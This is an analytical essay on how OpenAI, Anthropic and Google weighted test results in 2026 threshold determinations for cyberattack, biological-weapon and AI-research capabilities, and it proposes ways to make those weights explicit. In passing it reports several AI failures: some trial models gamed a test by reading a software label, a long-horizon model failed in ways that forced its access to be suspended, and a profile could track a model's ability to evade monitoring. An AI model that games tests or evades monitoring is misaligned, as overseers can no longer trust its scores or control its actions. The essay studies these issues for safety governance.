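A determination is a developer's recorded decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published determinations in three categories. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons, but fell short of High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI published no task weights, but its test results limit what they could have been.

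### Astra and cyberattacks

To judge whether Astra could attack many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI used automated tests, trials supervised by its own experts, and tests by an outside company, Irregular.

| Test | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into attacks | 100% | – |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Working out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
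| Irregular's Atomic challenges | Separate attack skills | 20 of 22 | – |
| CyScenarioBench, average | Long attacks | 59% | 27% |
| Sandbox Bench | Flaws in software like OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

An average of these results wouldn't have settled the matter, because it depends on how the tests are weighted. Astra's average over the six tests is 72% with equal weights. FrontierCyber is arguably closest to the threshold's wording because it uses real products. If it gets half the weight and the other tests get a tenth each, the average falls to 58%. Astra scores 38% on FrontierCyber alone.

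A rule that judged a model by its weakest result would have kept Astra below Critical. Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

In OpenAI's own trials, by contrast, Astra broke into both a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. It had web access and up to 64 helper agents, and the experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

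These two successes probably counted for more in OpenAI's decision than hundreds of automated challenges. That is defensible because the threshold concerns what a model can do, which a success proves. A failure may only mean that Astra had too little time or the wrong tools, so OpenAI treats all of its results as a lower bound. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference. Seven challenges are also a small sample, since a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

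Whether two targets count as "many" is harder to judge. OpenAI had to infer the breadth of Astra's ability from its record on less protected systems, where it found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. An assessor who required demonstrated success on ten hardened systems would have rated Astra below Critical on the same evidence.

Each test also has its own aggregation rule. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes full control of the target. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one from its training data. ExploitGym, a similar test, would have given no credit because it requires the attack to use the intended flaw. ExploitGym's rule is better for measuring a particular skill, but ExploitBench's may better reflect the danger, because the attack worked. OpenAI thinks recall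 of flaws from training may have inflated the 100% score, so it also tested Astra on flaws that became public only after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol.

On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. The first figure matters more if an attacker can retry freely, and the second matters more if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

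### Astra as an AI researcher

For the High level of self-improvement, where a model is worth a mid-career engineer to each researcher, OpenAI uses five sets of tasks:

- finding bugs in real research experiments;
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- speeding up the training of a small language model;
- improving an existing model with further training;
- solving machine-learning competition problems.

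Astra scored 78.05% on the first, or 32 of 41 bugs that had originally taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. The score was higher than Sol's but below OpenAI's indicative threshold, the preset score that points to High.

OpenAI doesn't combine the five results. In discussing them, it describes Astra's work on low-level code as strong but compares only the debugging score with a threshold, so falling short on debugging may have been almost enough to rule out a crossing. OpenAI takes debugging seriously as a possible early sign of research ability, because it mostly requires searching through large amounts of information rather than building anything new. If debugging does improve first, a model that falls short on it will probably fall short overall. But that order is uncertain for a system with uneven abilities, which could become very good at designing experiments before it can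 reliably repair them.

OpenAI discounts the small training task for a separate reason, which is that success on it doesn't show that a model could design and run training at full scale. None of the five tests involves choosing a research direction, so that task has no weight in the scores, although OpenAI could still consider it in its overall judgement.

OpenAI had also recently changed the task set. It dropped one older test because models were close to mastering it, and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. Removing an easy test can delay a crossing if the assessor uses an average. Suppose a model averages 0.60 on five hard tests and scores 0.95 on an old one. Its average is 0.66 with the old test and 0.60 without it, so it crosses a cut-off of 0.65 only if the old test is included.

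The decision is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, also in September, that it had built an automated research intern, because an intern who needs direction can be very useful without being as valuable as a mid-career engineer.

### Biology scores and the experts behind the cut-offs

OpenAI's High level for biological weapons covers helping novices create known threats. OpenAI believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of novices' main obstacles, so it uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten knowledge.

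| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. A rule that required all four would have kept the model below High.

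The count of three depends on OpenAI's choice to score refusals as correct answers. If it had scored them as wrong, Astra would have passed only two tests. Astra's training makes it decline many questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal may hide knowledge that a determined user could extract, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound. On the tacit knowledge test, the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. Astra scores 90% if refusals count as correct and 63%, below the indicative threshold, if they count as wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold.

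OpenAI is considering retiring the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures because they no longer distinguish well between strong models. Without these tests, the same model would have one pass and one fail.

OpenAI sets three of the cut-offs at about the 80th percentile of scores from experts who took the tests, in groups of 36, 19 and 12. For tacit knowledge, it uses the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted. These are demanding standards for a level that concerns novices. A beginner could gain a great deal from a model that is only as good as an average expert, and the average expert scored 22.1% on the virology test, where the cut-off is 31%. Cut-offs at the 80th percentile can therefore make a model cross later than the threat requires, while counting refusals as correct can make it cross earlier.

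Experts can't supply a cut-off in this way at the Critical level, which concerns new threats. OpenAI uses four prediction tests, mostly with unpublished laboratory data. The scales differ from row to row, and on the last test a lower score is better.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral particles | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
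| Cell entry | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra passed none of the cut-offs, so OpenAI didn't treat it as Critical. Internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts helped to set the last three. OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary and says they are difficult to set. An earlier survey of 20 experts had helped to set levels for two tests that OpenAI is now retiring. Astra scored 0% on one, against an indicative threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against 90%. OpenAI is retiring the first partly because some trial versions of the model had worked out from a label in the software that each question had a single right answer.

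The small number of experts made little difference this time. If 14 experts' answers typically differed from the average by 0.15, the average would be uncertain by about 0.04 (0.15/√14), much less than the 0.30 by which Astra missed the cell-entry level. If a later model came within 0.04 of a cut-off, a different panel could reverse the result. Asking more experts would reduce this error, but it wouldn't help if nobody knows which score on a prediction test corresponds to real danger.

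All four tests also measure novel design. OpenAI's discussions with outside specialists identified other bottlenecks, including creative ideas, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Testing only one bottleneck is enough if a user can't get past it without the model's help. But an expert who is already good at design may need help with the other steps, and the four tests give little information about such a user.

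SecureBio's results show that even the direction of progress can depend on the weights. Astra scored 0.6 points lower than Sol on one knowledge test and 6 points lower on another, but 14 points higher at independently reproducing biological AI models from published papers. With equal weights, Astra is 2.5 points ahead overall. If the test with the 6-point drop gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, Astra is 3.5 points behind.

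### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers new ones, and a model crosses it only if it can substitute for a rare expert.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It treated the model as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than before. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

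Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic asked teams to use it on two demanding projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report from any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic noted that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

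Speed alone would have supported a different decision. Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, so on the graders' estimate Mythos 5.2 made the work 7.5 times as fast, compared with 4.2 times for Opus 5.5. Only Mythos 5.2 would have crossed a threshold set at a fivefold saving of time. Anthropic evidently weighted feasibility and judgement heavily, which fits the threshold, because a rare expert is valuable largely for knowing which plans will work. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have triggered the threshold. Without a stated figure, outsiders can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 would be enough.

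The decision had less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic released the model to the public only with strong biological safeguards. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that those safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, though it found the assessment uncomfortably subjective. Part of the evidence was the survey in which none of 16 employees expected the model to become a replacement within three months. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its wider conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, and criticised the survey evidence as weak.

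The words "all the work" mean that a model's weakest result decides whether it crosses the threshold. An employee could answer no because the model failed at one important part of the job, no matter how well it did the rest. Different employees could have different parts in mind, so their 16 identical answers don't mean they agreed about the weights.

By July the threshold had changed to replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, so the dispute shifted to the doubling. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but that Anthropic didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. Better task-based tests couldn't easily settle the matter. *Anthropic's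 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk report, points out that models had already mastered the best existing ones.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. A cut-off of 2 lies inside that range, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the method.

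METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold should come before serious danger. Outsiders can't fully check the evidence because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

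Anthropic had written in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has a difficulty with its baseline, because METR compared the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling of the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If progress was faster in an earlier period, the multiple is smaller.

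Cotra also estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress might take a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, because progress depends on computing power as well as people and each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's estimate in April implied that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold. Staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold. Under the relation between productivity and progress given in the discussion of laboratory records, a 12-fold gain makes progress 2.1 times as fast on Cotra's figure, which is above the cut-off, and 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's, which is below it.

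On 9 November, four days after METR published its findings, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and judged that they had not crossed the AI research threshold. Mowshowitz strongly objects to that judgment, citing METR's central estimate of about 1.9. Taken at face value, that estimate is slightly below 2, so the decision is consistent with a rule that follows the best estimate, but it would be hard to defend under a rule that required Anthropic to rule out a doubling.

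### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* describes a "holistic assessment" for AI research, with two findings that correspond closely to Google's two thresholds. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which puts Argon below the acceleration level, where progress must be substantially faster than before. It also found that AI was automating some components of the research but that people remained involved. This keeps Argon below the automation level, which requires AI to do all the work of a research team.

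An average over components might have come closer to the threshold, because fully automated steps would offset those that still needed people. Google's automation level doesn't allow this. Its acceleration level does, if the automated steps save enough time overall, but it has no numerical cut-off. If Google had measured a 1.4-fold or 1.9-fold acceleration, as METR found at Anthropic, an assessor would still have had to decide whether that was "substantial".

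Google also assessed Argon against its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then tested safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation. This is consistent with Google finding that Argon reached the weapons and cyberattack levels, or being unable to rule that out.

### Who bears the burden of proof

OpenAI restricted Astra before it decided the model was Critical. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of early results, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. The system card that recorded Astra as Critical followed on 3 September.

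"Cannot rule out" acts like a lower cut-off. Suppose an assessor estimates the combined result A with a margin of error m on either side, and the cut-off is T. The model then crosses when

- A ≥ T − m, if it's enough that the assessor can't rule out a crossing;
- A ≥ T, if the assessor goes by the best estimate;
- A ≥ T + m, if the assessor requires proof of a crossing.

In the invented example with four releases, the cut-off is 0.75. With a margin of 0.10, the crossing date depends on where the burden of proof lies, whichever of the two sets of weights is used.

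| Standard | Cut-off for the estimate | Labour weights | Risk weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | 0.65 | Release 3 | Release 2 |
| Best estimate | 0.75 | Release 4 | Release 2 |
| Proof | 0.85 | None | Release 3 |

METR's highest estimate for Anthropic, 2.9, is about one and a half times its central estimate of 1.9. If that ratio always held, a doubling could not be ruled out once the central estimate reached about 1.3. This calculation is rough because METR's range reflects different methods and isn't a statistical margin of error.

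Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would put almost any model above almost any threshold, because no test excludes every possibility. The assessor therefore has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. A 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold might be tolerable if crossing it triggers more testing, but not if the threshold concerns a weapon worse than COVID-19. Developers seldom state what probability they would accept.

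| Determination | Decision | How the developer treated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Critical cyber, August | Not ruled out | Restricted work on the model at once |
| Astra, High biology | Treated as crossed | Precaution, despite one failed test |
| Astra, Critical biology | Not crossed | Kept the safeguards for High |
| Opus 4.6, entry-level researcher | Not crossed | Published a sabotage risk report anyway |
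| Mythos 5.1, CB-2 | Not crossed | Kept biological safeguards on the public version |
| Mythos 5.2, doubling of AI progress | Not crossed | Did not treat a plausible crossing as a crossing |

Precaution required the least extra work for High biology, because OpenAI already had the safeguards in place from earlier models. It is still working out which safeguards it would need at Critical. A developer might therefore be more willing to treat an uncertain result as a crossing when doing so has few consequences. The incentive that Williams and Freund described, to avoid declaring a threshold crossed when that would be burdensome, could contribute to this pattern. The evidence for the pattern is limited, because Astra missed most of the Critical biology cut-offs by a wide margin, which left less doubt to resolve, and because OpenAI's cyber restrictions in August were burdensome.

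Weakest-result rules, which require a model to master every step, add to the effect of the burden of proof. An assessor can keep a model below the threshold by pointing to one step it hasn't mastered, but needs evidence about every step to declare a crossing. For biological weapons, nobody can ethically test the whole sequence, so some step will always lack direct evidence. If Anthropic has to prove a crossing, that gap could keep a model below CB-2 indefinitely. The gap would count towards a crossing if Anthropic instead had to rule one out.

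The standard also affects how much a developer gains from good tests. Under "cannot rule out", a vague test widens the margin and leads to an earlier crossing, so a developer that believes its model is safe has reason to pay for better tests. If a crossing requires proof, a vague test delays it. A test that every new model passes can't rule out a crossing. OpenAI has already retired two older cybersecurity tests because models had mastered them.

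## Proposals for stating the weights, and the objections to them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made their 2026 decisions without publishing task weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the weights mattered. Researchers and some of the companies have suggested ways to make the weights explicit, or to make a threshold depend on fewer of them.

### Publishing the weights and testing others

Composite indicators combine several statistics into one score, for example to rank countries by quality of life. A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission advises people who build them to run sensitivity tests, varying the weights and other choices to see how much the results change.

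A developer could do the same before it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would publish its own weights, state which others it considers reasonable, and report whether any of them would change the decision. Suppose it accepts any weights that give each of the four task groups in the invented example between 10% and 40%. It doesn't have to try them all. The lowest possible average comes from putting as much weight as allowed on the lowest scores, which for release 2 gives

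0.4 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.57

Putting as much weight as allowed on the highest scores gives the highest possible average, about 0.86.

| Release | Lowest average | Highest average | Result with a cut-off of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.63 | Below under every weighting |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 | Depends on the weights |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | Depends on the weights |
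| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | Above under every weighting |

With no limits on the weights, the system could cross the threshold as early as release 1 or not at all. The limits narrow the dispute to releases 2 and 3, but the policy still needs a rule for those. The system crosses at release 2 if it only has to exceed the threshold under one reasonable weighting, and at release 4 if it has to do so under all of them.

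The "any" rule risks false alarms. It would impose biological safeguards on release 2 because the model is good at software and attacks, even though it fails at most laboratory science. The "every" rule risks missing a danger, since release 2 already succeeds at 95% of attacks. It is also easier for a reluctant developer to exploit. Adding a weighting to the reasonable set can delay a crossing under this rule but never bring it forward, so the developer only has to argue that some unusual weighting belongs in the set.

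Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and missed dangers as a value judgement that somebody has to make openly. That judgement can depend on what happens when a system crosses the threshold. A policy could use the "any" rule to trigger less disruptive measures, such as more testing, and the "every" rule to trigger a halt in development.

The two rules can give different results on real data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether progress had sped up on four measures and found strong evidence on three, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon. Progress has therefore accelerated under an "any" rule but not under an "every" rule. It has also accelerated under a majority rule, although the three measures aren't fully independent, because the same new kind of model, trained to reason at length, seems to have driven the acceleration on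 all of them.

The main objection to sensitivity tests is that someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. A developer that let each group's weight vary only between 24% and 26% would find that the weights hardly matter, but it would learn almost nothing if it allowed anything from 0% to 100%. The tests also leave out any task that nobody thought to list.

### Weights derived from estimated harm

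Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. The company then maps the ways a model could cause harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

Suppose an attack has two steps, breaking into a network and then avoiding detection. A model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 20%, so the whole attack succeeds 18% of the time. Raising the model's success rate at avoiding detection by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the overall success rate, while the same increase at breaking in adds only 0.2. Avoiding detection therefore has 4.5 times the weight. These weights change as the model improves, and would be equal if it succeeded at both steps equally often.

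If attackers make 50 attempts a year, 18% of them succeed, and each success costs $10 million, the expected harm is $90 million a year (50 × 0.18 × $10 million). A limit of $120 million a year corresponds to a success rate of 24%. If the model still breaks in 90% of the time, it reaches that limit when it avoids detection 27% of the time (0.24/0.9).

This method is weak because it depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. With 20 attempts a year, the threshold for avoiding detection rises to 67%, and with 200 it falls to 7%. There have been few incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in society.

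The uncertainty affects some weights more than others. The number of attempts does not change the 4.5-to-1 ratio, which follows from the structure of the attack, but it does change how much cyberattacks count relative to biological weapons, because each route adds its own attempts and damage to the total. A harm estimate may therefore be good enough to weight the steps of one attack even when it is too poor to compare different dangers or set a cut-off.

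Other industries offer little help in choosing the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable rates ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Whether an activity passes also depends on how regulators group the risks. US rules for rocket launches used to limit the risks from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each, and now limit all three together to 100 in a million. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

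Uncertain estimates also make it easier for a company to produce the number it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage, such as how much a model helps people acquire a dangerous agent or how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily steer the total.

### Profiles and warning levels

A policy can avoid weighing one ability against another by keeping the scores separate. It sets a level Tᵢ for each bottleneck task, rather than one threshold T for the average A, and requires action when the task's score sᵢ reaches Tᵢ. In the invented example, levels of 0.90 for attacks and 0.55 for laboratory science would require cyber safeguards at release 2 and biological ones at release 3.

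Developers can also set the levels well before the point of severe danger, as Google does with its tracked levels. For its threshold on automated research, Anthropic suggests it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For biology, such a level could use something a developer can safely measure, such as how much time a model saves a team on a harmless project or how often specialists have to correct its plans. Crossing it might only require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests. Koessler and colleagues propose responses of this kind for risk thresholds.

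More levels produce more false alarms. If a policy has ten independent levels and each gives a false alarm for 5% of releases, about 40% of releases will set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Staff may start to treat the warnings as routine.

Separate levels can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the level is 0.80 for each of two independent ways into a network, and a model scores 0.75 on both. The model triggers neither warning, but an attacker who can try both ways gets in 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²). Detecting such combinations requires combining the scores again, with a rule based on how the tasks relate to each other.

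### A limit on the time horizon

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing OpenAI's Critical level with a single measurable line, so that development would halt when METR's 50% time horizon reached two months. The post assumes that a good researcher without AI takes about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. It concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary, but argues that committing to a concrete figure in advance is not.

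The post estimates that this leaves roughly two years to prepare, if the horizon doubles every three and a half months. But the wait depends on whether "two months" means working time or calendar time. Two months of 40-hour weeks is about 350 hours, or 24 times METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the horizon would reach that length in 16 months at the same doubling rate. Two calendar months is about 1,460 hours, which would take 23 months. METR measures tasks in working time, so the 16-month figure fits its measure better. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that, even in working time, the wait could be anywhere from about 6 to 20 months.

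A more basic objection is that abilities count toward the line according to their share of METR's task set, which consists mostly of software and related work. Laboratory work has almost no weight, so a model could become very helpful to someone making a biological weapon without coming near the line. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In July 2025, METR found that they were 40 to 100 times longer for software than for computer use. If that gap persisted, a model with a two-month horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 3 to 9 hours in computer use.

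The software weighting is easier to defend for AI self-improvement, which is the only danger the post covers. Much of AI research is programming, and a model that could complete two-month programming projects would probably speed up that research a great deal. But the limit would be weak evidence of whether the model could choose a good research direction.

### Perplexity as a common gauge

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should use perplexity, a measure that needs no list of tasks, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

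Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and the perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half every time has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, so a model crosses a limit by falling below it.

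OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

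Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that performance in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity has improved along with it.

Perplexity still has weights, which come from the text. If the tokens fall into groups, the loss is

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + … + fₖLₖ

where f is each group's share of the tokens and L with the same number is the average loss on that group. An ability therefore counts according to how often, and how much, it helps to predict the text. Suppose one token in a thousand is predictable only to a model that has learned about a certain kind of security flaw. If training raises the probability of those tokens from 5% to 37%, the loss on them falls by 2 but the overall loss falls by only 0.002. Making every other token just 1% more probable, for example 50.5% instead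 of 50%, lowers the overall loss by about 0.01, or five times as much.

Knowing how to grow a virus would hardly ever help a model predict OpenAI's code. This matters less as long as all abilities improve together, but a threshold is most useful when one ability improves at a different rate from the rest.

The most serious gap is that the loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure.

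Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a broad capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

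Kaplan also warned that a developer could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model weaker. Making the model overconfident could do this. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. Its loss is 0.59. A second model answers 85% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.70, because each mistake adds much more to the loss. A rule covering models with a loss below 0.65 would apply only to the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity.

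The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Kaplan would therefore track the loss as one entry in what amounts to a profile, alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

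Comparing losses between companies is difficult too, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicts the page better but has a higher loss per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to agree on the text, and few would want to hand over their private code.

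An AI system could reach even a well-measured limit with little warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test data are limited.

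In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for limits on superintelligence relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, writes that they refer to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, and dismisses the plan as a fancy way of having no limits. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code has no obvious human equivalent, so perplexity alone couldn't show how far a model was ahead of people.

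### The case for judgement

Any fixed measure gives developers something to aim at or avoid, as Kaplan's warning about loss illustrates. Fixed weights also go out of date. If defenders close one route of attack, the skills it needed matter less, and a new route may depend on a skill that had no weight.

Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry therefore require developers to make a strong argument for safety but do not specify how. Anthropic admits the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

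OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this caution. It describes limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in ways that tests before its deployment had not revealed, so OpenAI suspended access. It then built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour. If a policy's task set had been fixed before this trial, the new failures would have had no weight.

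These are good reasons to let developers revise their weights, but weaker reasons to keep them unstated. A developer that relies on judgement still gives some results more weight than others, and it can choose those weights after seeing which ones produce the more convenient answer. Koessler and colleagues support setting risk limits in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. A developer could publish default weights before testing and explain any later change. It could then still adjust the weights for a new threat, and outsiders could see whether its changes consistently delayed crossing the threshold.

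### What outside review can add

Anthropic thinks the best long-term arrangement is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Until then, independent auditors and standards bodies could review these cases voluntarily.

Outside reviewers can apply their own weights to a developer's data. METR did this, and its estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied with the choice of benchmarks. Reviewers can also check whether a developer chose its weights before or after seeing the results, and they may notice a missing task that people inside the company have stopped thinking about. The post on OpenAI's red line goes further and proposes that independent bodies decide whether a threshold has been crossed, because the companies have a commercial interest in continuing.

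OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot doesn't necessarily give them a say in whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

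OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common measurements across the industry, which would make it harder for each developer to choose the task set that suits it. The risk is that a task missing from the common set would have zero weight everywhere, whereas today one company may test for something that another leaves out.

Independent reviewers can't supply evidence that nobody can ethically collect, such as a complete test of making a biological weapon. Their independence also doesn't help them decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide what risk is acceptable, because it involves questions such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. An auditor invited by a developer has no better claim than the developer to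 answer those questions for everyone else.
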